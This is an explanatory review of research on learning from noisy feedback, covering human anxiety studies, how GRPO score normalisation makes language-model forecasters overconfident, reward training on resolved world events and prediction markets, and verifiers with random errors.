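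Deshmukh and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Trait anxiety selectively amplifies reward learning under uncertainty*, found a pattern closer to the theory. Among 48 people choosing between three options, the more anxious learned too fast from rewards in slowly changing blocks with medium or high noise. Their learning rates were about 0.25 above the best ones for the task, and in the noisiest of these blocks they also earned less. There was no such difference in learning rates when the options changed quickly. The researchers had also predicted that anxious people would learn faster from punishments, but this did not happen.

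The largest study gives the theory only limited support. In *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, Fang and Piray (2026) gave the bird task to 2,532 people. On average, learning rates again rose with volatility and fell with noise. The researchers picked out 349 people who responded to volatility but clearly raised their learning rates when noise increased, and 315 with the opposite problem. The first group scored higher on a combined measure of anxiety and depression (p = 0.023), but by less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

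Across the whole sample, people's sensitivity to noise had no detectable relationship with anxiety and depression (p = 0.43). People with higher anxiety and depression scores tended to have higher learning rates overall (p < 0.001), but the scores accounted for only about 0.5% of the variation in learning rates. These people seem to update slightly more after every kind of error, which is a different problem from mistaking noise for change.

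## Language models predicting gene experiments, and how score normalisation made them overconfident

In the tracking experiments, people had to judge how far to move an estimate after each outcome, and many moved it too far after chance events. When a language model learns from rewards, the training program calculates the size of each step. In GRPO, this calculation includes normalisation, which means dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Bereket and Leskovec, computer scientists at Stanford, found that this division makes models extremely overconfident when outcomes are random, even if the reward is a proper scoring rule.

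The researchers were interested in using scientific experiments as a source of rewards, because a model that learns from experimental results could learn things nobody has written down yet. But experimental results vary by chance, and earlier work had mostly tried training with rewards on mathematics and programming.

### Four ways to calculate an advantage

Bereket and Leskovec compared four methods. In each one, the model states the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and its reward is the negative of the logarithmic score. The methods differ in how they calculate the advantage:

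- PPO subtracts the reward that a second model predicts.
- RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) subtracts the average reward of the other forecasts in the group.
- GRPO subtracts the average reward of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation.
- GRPO without normalisation subtracts the group's average and leaves out the division.

RLOO and GRPO without normalisation are almost the same method. In a group of four, the RLOO advantage is always 4/3 times the unnormalised GRPO advantage, so the two methods should produce similar models. PPO computes its baseline differently, which makes it a more independent comparison.

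### A task with known probabilities

The first experiment used 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own probability of a yes, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each question had a single yes-or-no answer, drawn using its category's probability. A very simple program stood in for the language model. It picked one of 99 forecasts, from 1% to 99%, and learned separate preferences for each category. It could represent the true probabilities almost perfectly, so large errors had to come from the training method.

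With GRPO, the model ended up forecasting 99% for every category with a true probability above 50%, and 1% for every category below it. The other three methods produced forecasts close to the true probabilities. The table also includes the results of the second experiment, on genes:

| Method | Calibration error, simulated | Ranking | Accuracy | Calibration error, genes | Ranking | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
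| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without normalisation | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

"Ranking" is the chance that a randomly chosen yes outcome had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen no outcome, with ties counting as half. "Accuracy" is the share of outcomes that fell on the side of 50% that the model favored.

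GRPO's calibration error on the simulated task matches the error expected from a model that predicts only 1% or 99%. If the true probabilities above 50% are evenly spread, they average 75%, which is 24 points below a forecast of 99%. The gap is the same size for probabilities below 50%, so the calibration error should be about 0.24.

Accuracy doesn't reveal the overconfidence, because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. The model is right about 75% of the time, as would be someone who knew every category's true probability. But the model ranks categories somewhat less well, because it gives the same forecast to one with a true probability of 55% and one with 95%.

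The model trained with GRPO also did badly on the reward it was supposed to maximize. For an event with a true probability of 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected logarithmic penalty of 0.61. A forecast of 99% has an expected penalty of 1.39, which is worse than the 0.69 from always forecasting 50%.

PPO and GRPO can both update the model several times on the same batch of forecasts, with clipping to limit how far the policy moves. The researchers tested whether this caused the overconfidence. The results were nearly the same with one update per batch and with ten, and even with a very strict clipping limit.

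### Predicting the effects of genes

The second experiment used Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters. The data came from a published study in which biologists used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to lower the activity of about 2,000 genes and measured how gene activity changed in individual cells. Bereket and Leskovec condensed these measurements into 50 patterns of activity and described each pattern by 15 marker genes. They then asked the model how likely it was that lowering a particular gene's activity would strongly affect a particular pattern.

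The model could reason in writing before giving a probability from 1% to 99%. Training went through the data 16 times, and each group contained four forecasts for the same question. The researchers tested the model on genes it had not seen in training.

GRPO again produced a badly overconfident model, with a calibration error of 0.292 compared with 0.036 to 0.040 for the other methods. The model was 67% accurate, so its calibration error would have been only slightly higher, at about 0.32, if it had always answered 1% or 99%.

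The researchers tested the other three models at the point in training where each had scored best on separate validation data, which was near the end. They tested the GRPO model at the same point to see what it converged to, although its validation reward had started falling early on. Stopping sooner would probably have given an error below 0.292, but a training method that must be stopped early to avoid ruining the forecasts still has a serious defect.

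This task tests learning from random outcomes less cleanly than the simulated one. Each question has one recorded answer, and better knowledge of biology could reduce some of the model's uncertainty. The researchers also chose equal numbers of strong effects and non-effects, although strong effects are rare for most patterns. If only 5% of the effects in a real experiment were strong, a 70% forecast calibrated on the balanced data should fall to about 11%. A biologist would therefore need to correct the "well-calibrated" models' probabilities before using them to plan an experiment.

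### How the division reverses a comparison

A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and a group contains two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9. The reward is the negative of the Brier score, which gives these losses and advantages:

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss for the forecast 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
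| Loss for the forecast 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Advantage of 0.9 without normalisation | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Advantage of 0.9 with normalisation | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

The calibrated forecast has the lower average loss. Without normalisation, the forecast of 0.9 has an average advantage of −0.02, so training correctly makes it less likely.

With normalisation, the program divides by 0.04 when the event happens and by 0.16 when it doesn't. The forecast of 0.9 then has an advantage of +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in the other 30%, for an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training favors it over the honest forecast.

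A proper scoring rule discourages exaggerated forecasts by making the occasional loss large enough to outweigh the frequent small gains. Dividing by the spread of the scores makes the gains and losses the same size, so only how often each forecast is closer to the outcome matters. If an event is more likely than not, the higher of two forecasts is closer more often, so pairwise comparisons favor raising the forecast to 99%.

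*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also notes that when a group has two answers, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. It studies a different problem, in which an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group. In that setting, larger groups added a second distortion, which rose and fell as group size increased instead of shrinking steadily.

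### The bias in larger groups

In a group with many different forecasts, the advantages are no longer all +1 or −1, but the two outcomes still get the wrong weights. Write p for the true probability and r(f, 1) and r(f, 0) for the rewards that a forecast f receives if the event does or doesn't happen. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the model's average rewards in those two cases. The true advantage of f is

A = p(r(f, 1) − μ₁) + (1 − p)(r(f, 0) − μ₀)

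Subtracting the group's average without dividing gives an expected advantage of A(G − 1)/G, where G is the size of the group. The factor (G − 1)/G appears because the average includes each forecast's own score. It shrinks every advantage by the same proportion, so the comparison between forecasts stays correct.

With normalisation, Bereket and Leskovec derive approximately

p(r(f, 1) − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p)(r(f, 0) − μ₀)/σ₀

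where σ₁ and σ₀ are the typical standard deviations of the group's rewards when the event does and doesn't happen. (The derivation assumes a large group and leaves out the tiny constant in the denominator.) If σ₁ and σ₀ are equal, the division changes only the size of the update. If σ₀ is larger, the program gives too little weight to the cases in which the event doesn't happen, which are the cases that punish high forecasts.

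*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes. It shows that with large groups, normalisation has the same effect on an update as replacing the true probabilities with different ones. Each new probability is the outcome's true probability divided by the spread of rewards under that outcome, with the results rescaled to add up to 1.

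In the example with forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9, the spreads are 0.04 and 0.16. Dividing each outcome's probability by its spread gives 0.7/0.04 = 17.5 for the event and 0.3/0.16 = 1.875 against it. The effective target is therefore 17.5/19.375, or about 0.90, although the event has a 70% chance.

### Why the forecasts keep getting more extreme

The spreads depend on the model's current forecasts, so the target moves as the model learns. Suppose the forecasts cluster tightly around a value m. A small change in the forecast changes the Brier penalty at a rate of 2(1 − m) if the event happens and 2m if it doesn't. The two spreads are therefore in the ratio (1 − m) to m, and the effective target is

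pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − m))

This is simpler in terms of odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The target's odds equal the true odds multiplied by the odds of the model's current forecast. If the true probability is 70% and the model already forecasts 70%, both odds are 7 to 3. Their product is 49 to 9, so the target is 84%. Once the model forecasts 84%, the target rises to 93%, and then to 97%. It stops rising only when it reaches the highest forecast available, which was 99% in these experiments.

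The logarithmic score gives the same formula because its two spreads are in the same ratio. If an event's true probability is exactly 50%, the target equals the model's current forecast, so training does not move the forecast toward 50%.

Bereket and Leskovec found this feedback loop by simulating groups of 1,000 forecasts for an event with a 70% probability. When the simulated model spread its forecasts evenly from 1% to 99%, the normalised advantages were close to the true ones. When the forecasts clustered around 70%, normalisation overestimated the advantage of higher forecasts, and the error grew when the forecasts clustered near 100%. The pattern was similar with the Brier score. They suspected that it would hold for strictly proper scoring rules in general, but did not prove it.

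Ye and colleagues show that normalisation doesn't always push toward overconfidence, since the effective target can also be less extreme than the truth or shift probability between outcomes. With two outcomes, for example, if forecasts cluster at 40% for an event with a 70% chance, the effective target is 61%. But the target rises with the forecasts and soon passes 70%. With more than two outcomes, how the forecasts will move is harder to predict.

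### More data doesn't remove the bias

Noise and bias can both make an update favor the worse answer, but only noise averages out. Without normalisation, the forecast of 0.9 in the example scores better than 0.7 on 70% of events, but its average advantage is −0.02. After about 84 such events, that average is two standard errors below zero, so the combined updates will usually favor 0.7.

With normalisation, the average settles at +0.4, which is two standard errors above zero after about 21 events. More events make the program favor the wrong forecast more reliably. Drawing more forecasts for each event doesn't help, because the formula for the effective target already assumes a large group.

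Leaving out the division in score normalisation fixes the overconfidence. People who abandoned a good rule after a miss would have done better to average over more trials before changing it, but more averaging wouldn't help here because the program is averaging the wrong quantity.

### Why researchers divide by the spread at all

Normalisation has a reasonable purpose when each answer is definitely right or wrong. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that it adjusts the step size to each question. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, its rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, and dividing by it doubles the update. If the model succeeds 10% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.3, and dividing by it multiplies the update by about 3.3. The larger step is safe on the second question because the expected reward there changes more smoothly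 as the model's parameters change.

When a question has a fixed correct answer and the group of sampled answers is large, its scores have only one possible spread at any point in training. Dividing by that spread changes how much the question counts, but not which answers the update favors. When the outcome is random, the same question has two possible spreads, and the outcome determines which one the program divides by. A method that divides by the spread can therefore work well on mathematics and fail on forecasts.

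Ge and colleagues prove that normalisation can speed up training. Their main result assumes that each question has one correct answer and that learning to answer one question doesn't interfere with learning to answer another. Normalisation then gives a better guarantee on the speed of learning if the average standard deviation of the rewards is below 0.4, which corresponds to success rates below 20% or above 80%.

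In their experiments on mathematics problems, normalisation helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no statistically detectable difference to one with 7 billion. *Learning to Correct* (2026) found that it helped models learn a maze task from fewer samples. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with about a billion parameters reached 52.9% and 54.4% on school mathematics in two runs without normalisation or an adjustment for answer length, against 52.6% in a standard run, but the difference was no larger than the variation between runs.

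So even for questions with fixed answers, the benefit of normalising scores seems to be modest and to depend on the model and the task. Calibrated forecasts matter more than this benefit. The choice would be harder for someone training one model on both mathematics and forecasting, but they could normalise the scores for the mathematics questions only.

### Tests on other models and tasks

Bereket and Leskovec's language-model evidence is limited to one small model, one kind of question and groups of four forecasts. Ye and colleagues provide the strongest check on whether the result extends further. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to forecast real events, many with several possible outcomes. Each group contained 16 forecasts. Their paired runs differed only in whether the program divided by the standard deviation.

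With a logarithmic reward, the final Brier score was 0.779 with normalisation and 0.687 without it. (This version sums the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so it ranges from 0 to 2.) The model had scored 0.731 before training, so training with normalisation made its forecasts worse. With a Brier reward, the score was 0.763 with normalisation and 0.673 without it. Part of that gap came from unusable answers, which received the worst possible score and were much more common with normalisation.

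In both pairs, the normalised model was too confident, while the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The gene experiment showed the same pattern in a much smaller model. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, also leave out the division when they train on news events, to preserve the scoring rule's incentive for honesty.

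A less favorable result comes from *EmoCaliber* (2025), a project in which a model with 7 billion parameters names the emotion that an image conveys and states how confident it is. The researchers tried two rewards for the stated confidence, each with and without normalisation. The table shows the average Brier scores, on the usual scale from 0 to 1:

| Reward for confidence | With normalisation | Without normalisation |
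| --- | --- | --- |
| Brier | 0.350 | 0.337 |
| Logarithmic | 0.341 | 0.200 |

The model had scored 0.205 before this stage of training. The results with the logarithmic reward match those of Bereket and Leskovec, who used that reward in both their experiments. But with the Brier reward, leaving out the division hardly helped, and the model remained severely overconfident.

The derivation doesn't predict this failure, since the unnormalised Brier reward should favor calibrated confidence. A possible reason is that the Brier score gives a weak signal once a model is already very confident. If its answer is wrong, lowering the stated confidence from 99% to 90% reduces the penalty by 0.17 under the Brier score and by 2.3 under the logarithmic score. Separate rewards for a correct answer and the right format could have outweighed this weak signal. The researchers didn't test this explanation,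 and they report that training on the task was unstable, with small changes in the setup leading to very different results. Ye and colleagues' success with an unnormalised Brier reward suggests that the problem isn't general.

Other researchers have found causes of poor calibration besides normalisation. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) tried to train a model to estimate a team's chance of winning during an American football game by rewarding it for single outcomes. They attribute the method's failure to noise in those outcomes and to damage that training did to the model's written reasoning. For questions with fixed answers, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that improving accuracy and improving calibration require conflicting changes to the model. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues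 (2026) used GRPO with a Brier reward to teach a model how likely its answers were to be wrong. Its calibration error was 15.7%, compared with 7.2% when they trained it on estimated probabilities.

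## Language models trained on resolved world events

Leaving out the division removes a bias from training on random outcomes, but each outcome still depends partly on luck. This is a particular problem with news events because an election, unlike a biology experiment, can't be repeated to check the result. If a model correctly gives an event an 80% chance, there is still a 20% chance that the event won't happen and the model will receive a Brier penalty of 0.64 instead of 0.04.

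The results also come late. In their 2026 comparison of scoring rules, Turtel and colleagues asked, for example, whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before March 1, 2026, with a forecast date of December 3, 2025. A model that had to wait three months for each score would learn very slowly, so most researchers train on events that have already happened and try to hide from the model everything published after the forecast date.

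### Many forecasts, one outcome

All the forecasts in a GRPO group share one outcome. Suppose each of them pushes the model in some direction. The push from forecast i on question n is

uₙᵢ = c + oₙ + eₙᵢ

Here c is the average push over all questions and everything that could have happened. The term oₙ is the deviation due to question n and how it turned out, and eₙᵢ is the deviation due to which forecasts the model happened to draw. With G forecasts on each of N questions, the average push contains N values of o but N × G values of e. If the questions are independent, its variance is

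σₒ²/N + σₑ²/(N × G)

where σₒ² and σₑ² are the variances of the two deviations. (This ignores a slight dependence between forecasts that arises because the program compares each one with the group's average.) If both variances equal 1, the results in thousandths are:

| Questions | Forecasts per question | Noise from outcomes | Noise from sampling | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
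| 1,000 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.06 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

The last two rows both use 16,000 forecasts, but spreading them over more questions reduces the noise far more than making more forecasts per question. With 1,000 questions, extra forecasts cannot bring the total below 1.00.

Subtracting the group's average score doesn't solve this. If an unlikely event happens, most of the forecasts score badly, and the subtraction removes the drop in score they share. But the outcome also determines whether the higher or lower forecasts in the group score better, and the subtraction doesn't remove that effect.

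Ye and colleagues trained their model to forecast the same event on several dates, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 combinations of event and date. Compared with training on one date per event, this lowered the Brier score from 0.668 to 0.626, on the scale that runs from 0 to 2. The extra dates add no new outcomes, so they can't average out the luck in the existing 1,028, and the benefit probably came from practice with different amounts of evidence. The score improved by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead and by only 0.017 for those made within three days of the end.

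### Training on more than 100,000 questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A contract's price serves as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. The researchers collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions, picked a random forecast date for each and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative of the Brier score, or −1 if the model gave no usable probability.

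A second set of experiments added 100,000 questions that a computer system had generated. (The number is 90,000 in the paper's conclusion.) Three of the five authors, including the first, worked at Lightning Rod Labs, which owns the system, so they had a commercial interest in the results.

The model trained on each question once, in chronological order. When the researchers repeated questions, it memorized the answers instead of learning to forecast. Avoiding repetition limits how much a model can learn from each event. A model can also memorize the answers to mathematics problems, but those answers are always correct, whereas memorizing an unlikely outcome teaches it something misleading about similar events.

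When the model was trained with standard GRPO and no safeguards, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at an event with Emmanuel Macron, the model called the probability "extremely low, almost zero" and answered 0.000. Extreme forecasts aren't always wrong, since some events are close to certain, but a forecast of exactly zero rules out something that could happen.

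Dividing by the standard deviation encourages overconfidence. When the researchers removed this step, only 7.9% of forecasts fell in the extreme bands, but the model began to produce garbled text. It switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a question about the quarterback Patrick Mahomes, and elsewhere left words and sentences unfinished. The Brier reward depends only on the final number, so it does not directly discourage nonsense in the text before it.

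The researchers then penalized gibberish, out-of-place text in other languages and answers without an explanation. With these safeguards and the larger set of questions, both problems became less severe, and 13.1% of forecasts were in the extreme bands. Because they changed the safeguards and the amount of data together, these results don't show how much the safeguards helped.

### A lead over o1 and a gap to the market

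The test used 1,265 later Polymarket questions. The best results came from ReMax, a method that subtracts a learned baseline and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Turtel and colleagues combined seven forecasts from this model into an ensemble. A lower number is better in both columns:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
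| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without normalisation | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax ensemble | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The ensemble's lead over o1 was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, while the lead of the model trained with GRPO without normalisation wasn't significant. Combining seven forecasts probably helped the ensemble too. Because o1 is now an old model, the comparison with the market is more informative. Training closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and Polymarket prices, leaving a difference of 0.039 that chance can't plausibly explain.

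A forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still make money if its forecasts contain information that the prices don't reflect. Turtel and colleagues simulated one-share bets on every question, adding a cent to each price for trading costs. The ensemble made $52 on bets that cost $433, and o1 made $39. If the prices were calibrated, the variance of the payoff from one share would average 0.151, the same as the market's Brier score. The total profit from 1,265 independent bets would then have a standard deviation of √(1,265 × 0.151), or about $14. The ensemble's $52 profit is nearly four times that, but its $13 lead over o1 is much weaker evidence of a real difference between the two.

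Almost all of the profit came from questions with prices between 40% and 60%, where the ensemble's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When prices were close to 0% or 100%, betting against the market worked no better than chance.

These calculations and the paper's confidence intervals for the Brier scores assume that the questions are independent, but questions about the same election or press conference are not. Suppose the 1,265 questions came in clusters of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 between results in the same cluster. They would contain as much information as 1,265/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 450, independent questions. The standard errors would be 1.7 times as large, and the ensemble's lead over o1 would no longer be significant. The actual correlation could be higher or lower. Ye and colleagues addressed part of this problem by resampling whole events,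 with all their forecast dates, to calculate confidence intervals.

### How the future leaks into the past

A test on past events is valid only if the model doesn't already know what happened. The most obvious danger is that the model saw the answer in its pretraining text. Ye and colleagues avoided this by training only on events after their model's public release.

Search results can also reveal the answer, because websites update old pages and search services sometimes give the wrong publication date. Turtel and colleagues used another model, OpenAI's o3, to check the prompts for news that was not yet available on the forecast date, and discarded the test questions where it found any. They also tested only on questions with forecast dates later than the last outcome in the training data.

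Selecting only questions that have already resolved can reveal their answers. Suppose a researcher collects resolved questions in June, and one asks whether a minister will resign before the end of the year. It must have resolved to "yes", because it could not resolve to "no" until the year ended. A model could learn that questions of this form usually resolve to "yes". Turtel and colleagues therefore kept a test question only if its original closing date had passed when they built the dataset.

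Small leaks matter because the differences between forecasters are small. If a model has a Brier score of 0.20 on questions without a leak, and leaks reveal the answer to one question in 20, its overall score falls to 0.19. That 0.01 improvement is close to the ensemble's lead over o1, although a leak in the headlines could have helped both.

Comparing a model with a market can also be unfair to the model, because a market price just before an event ends reflects news that was unavailable to a model without web access. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which tested 15 models on 208 questions, therefore used the market price at each model's training cutoff, or the market's opening price if nobody had traded by then.

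### Waiting for tomorrow's answers

Asking about events that haven't happened yet is the surest way to prevent leaks. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used questions whose answers were due the next day. Each evening at 8:00, the system issued 500 questions based on 72 websites, such as whether the high temperature in Dallas would be 84–85°F on a given date. Three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters searched the web and made four forecasts per question. At 8:30 the next evening, the system looked up the outcomes, scored the forecasts with the negative Brier score and updated the models with GRPO.

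After training the models for eight days, the researchers tested every daily version of each model on the same 500 questions on the same day, so later versions had no advantage from more recent news. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over the eight days.

In a five-day check, the system couldn't retrieve an answer for about 36% of the questions, and the researchers discarded these. At that rate, the models learned from about 2,600 outcomes. Because the period was only eight days, many of these outcomes depended on the same week's weather, news and market movements. Questions about cancelled or delayed events were more likely to drop out, so the remaining questions may not be typical.

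Han and colleagues did not block the models' searches from returning prediction markets or betting odds, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to look up the crowd's forecast. That would be a useful skill, but it wouldn't show that the models had become better at judging evidence.

The trained models also improved on a separate daily benchmark with several kinds of questions, and sometimes beat GPT-5.4 with web search. But the benchmark has at most 50 questions a day, and its scores vary widely. In another comparison on the same benchmark, GPT-5.4's overall score ranged from 22 to 47 out of 100 over four days.

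### Rewarding the search for evidence

The headlines in Turtel and colleagues' experiment were fixed before training, so the model couldn't learn to look for better evidence. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let a model search for evidence during training. The model has 35 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion at a time. It could make up to three web searches, read pages and look up financial data before giving a probability. Its reward was 1 minus the Brier score, or 0.55 if it gave no forecast.

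The training set contained 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions, and the test set contained 265 later ones. Each question was priced between 10% and 90% on the forecast date, which excluded those the crowd had effectively settled. The model made eight forecasts per question, so training used about 17,000 forecasts but only 2,113 outcomes. To prevent the answers from leaking, the system blocked prediction-market sites, removed material dated after the forecast and had another model check each remaining result.

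On the test questions, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 and between 0.273 and 0.286 for three other commercial models. Each unanswered question counted as 0.25. The trained model cost about 5% as much to run as Opus 4.5, which was no longer Anthropic's newest model by then.

A lead of 0.002 on 265 questions is no evidence of a difference, though the paper describes it as beating the frontier models. If the score differences varied from question to question as much as those between the ReMax ensemble and o1, the standard error would be about 0.01. A lead of 0.002 would then need roughly 30,000 questions to reach two standard errors.

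A forecaster who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than any model in the test scored without seeing the market price. Seeing the price improved the models' scores more than any training did, bringing them to between 0.186 and 0.215. Even then, none reliably beat the crowd, which scored 0.189.

The evidence for improved calibration is stronger. The model's calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and by 30–40% in two other versions of the experiment. With ten bins of about 26 questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an apparent error of about 0.07. The model also gave a forecast on nearly every question, up from 79%, and made fewer searches per forecast, 2.25 instead of 3.8.

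A single search can change a forecast substantially. In one recorded example, the trained model was asked whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30, 2026. After several searches, it put the probability at 8%. Its last search returned an article about active negotiations, and it raised the estimate to 75%. It then submitted 20% because the talks were going through intermediaries. No meeting took place, so the forecast scored well, but 8% would have scored better.

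Afifi and colleagues attribute their results to learning how to search. An experiment by Ye and colleagues suggests that such gains usually come less from better searching than from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities. Ye's group collected the articles that their model found before and after training, and gave each set to several models that couldn't search. Those models' Brier scores were 0.011 to 0.016 better with the articles found after training. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better.

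### Better knowledge or better use of probabilities?

A model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about particular events. In Turtel and colleagues' 2026 data, the event happened in 28.5% of the test questions. A model that always answered 28.5% would score 0.285 × 0.715 = 0.204, better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that training only on outcomes can encourage models to fall back on such base rates.

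The best model in that comparison was a 120-billion-parameter model that Turtel and colleagues trained on 7,076 questions. Its Brier score on 965 test questions fell from 0.186 to 0.165, and its calibration error fell by about half, from 0.110 to 0.057. It also got better at ranking events that happened above those that didn't (from 0.725 to 0.751). A uniform shift toward lower probabilities can't produce that improvement. *Future-as-Label* (2026), from the same company, reports a 27% lower Brier score and half the calibration error for a 32-billion-parameter model.

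The 2026 comparison also used a statistical model to estimate how much of each improvement came from less bias, more information about the events, and less random scatter in the forecasts. Training on the Brier score added the most information, while training on the logarithmic score reduced scatter the most. This difference matters to people using the forecasts because averaging several forecasts removes much of the scatter but can't supply missing information. The researchers trained most versions only once. When they repeated the Brier and logarithmic versions with three random seeds, the small differences in overall score changed from run to run, but Brier training still added more information and logarithmic training still reduced scatter more.

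### Are the best systems better than the market?

The best forecasting systems now perform about as well as expert human forecasters, but the evidence that they beat market prices is weak. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), the top system on its benchmark was statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. That system, from Cassi AI, combines searches with forecasts from several models, and its success isn't direct evidence about training on outcomes.

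Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, so it also has an interest in the answer. It objected that ForecastBench gives models the market prices for many questions, and that one older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. The human forecasts also dated from 2024.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench with market prices. It found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for multiple tests. The comparison slightly favored the market, because it used prices from ten days after the ones in the prompts. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Other people had singled out those two beforehand, so it is reasonable to test them without the correction, and both then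 look more accurate than the market (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017).

Benchmark organizers also ran their own models with and without the prices. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the models typically scored 51.5 without prices and 68.1 with them. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

Comparisons with people are more favorable. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind a team of ten professional forecasters, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had been 20 points behind. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that training on outcomes raised an open 120-billion-parameter model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, level with the best general models in its test. Predicting the previous tournament's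 base rate for every question would have scored 22.3.

Some developers claim much larger successes in trading. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes meeting a founder whose system had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Profits like this are hard to interpret. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) found that a few correct bets could outweigh many losses when forecasts differed greatly from market prices. Sixteen double-or-nothing wins in a row would turn $35 into more than $2 million. A trader betting on fair coin flips has about a 1 in 65,000 chance of doing that, but if many thousands of people try, one of them may well succeed, and the winner is the most likely to talk about it.

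## Language models trained with checks that err at random

In the forecasting experiments, the outcomes depended partly on luck, but the researchers could usually record them correctly. With mathematics problems, the uncertainty comes from the check. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors, report typical error rates on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

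The false negative rate (FN) is the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects, and the false positive rate (FP) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If a model answers correctly with probability s, its average observed reward is

s(1 − FN) + (1 − s)FP = FP + (1 − FP − FN)s

The first FP on the right does not depend on how good the model is, so it cancels when training compares one answer with another. The factor 1 − FP − FN, called Youden's index or J, multiplies every real difference between answers. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. The rule-based checker's J was about 0.90 and the language model's about 0.50.

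Suppose two ways of solving a problem succeed 60% and 50% of the time, and the verifier has a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2. Then J = 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the success rates appear to be 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.52 and 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.45. The difference shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07, but the random variation in each try stays about the same. The expected difference therefore takes about 406 tries of each method to reach two standard errors, instead of 196. The number of tries grows by a factor of roughly 1/J², which is 2.04 here and would be 25 if J were 0.2.

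### Does noise change the speed or the destination?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether random checking errors merely slow training down or change where it ends up. Their model follows the probability s that a language model answers one question correctly. In the simplest version, GRPO changes s at the rate

η × (J/σ) × [s(1 − s)]²

where η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. The middle factor is the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers. Their average observed rewards differ by J, and GRPO divides by σ. The last factor makes learning slow when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

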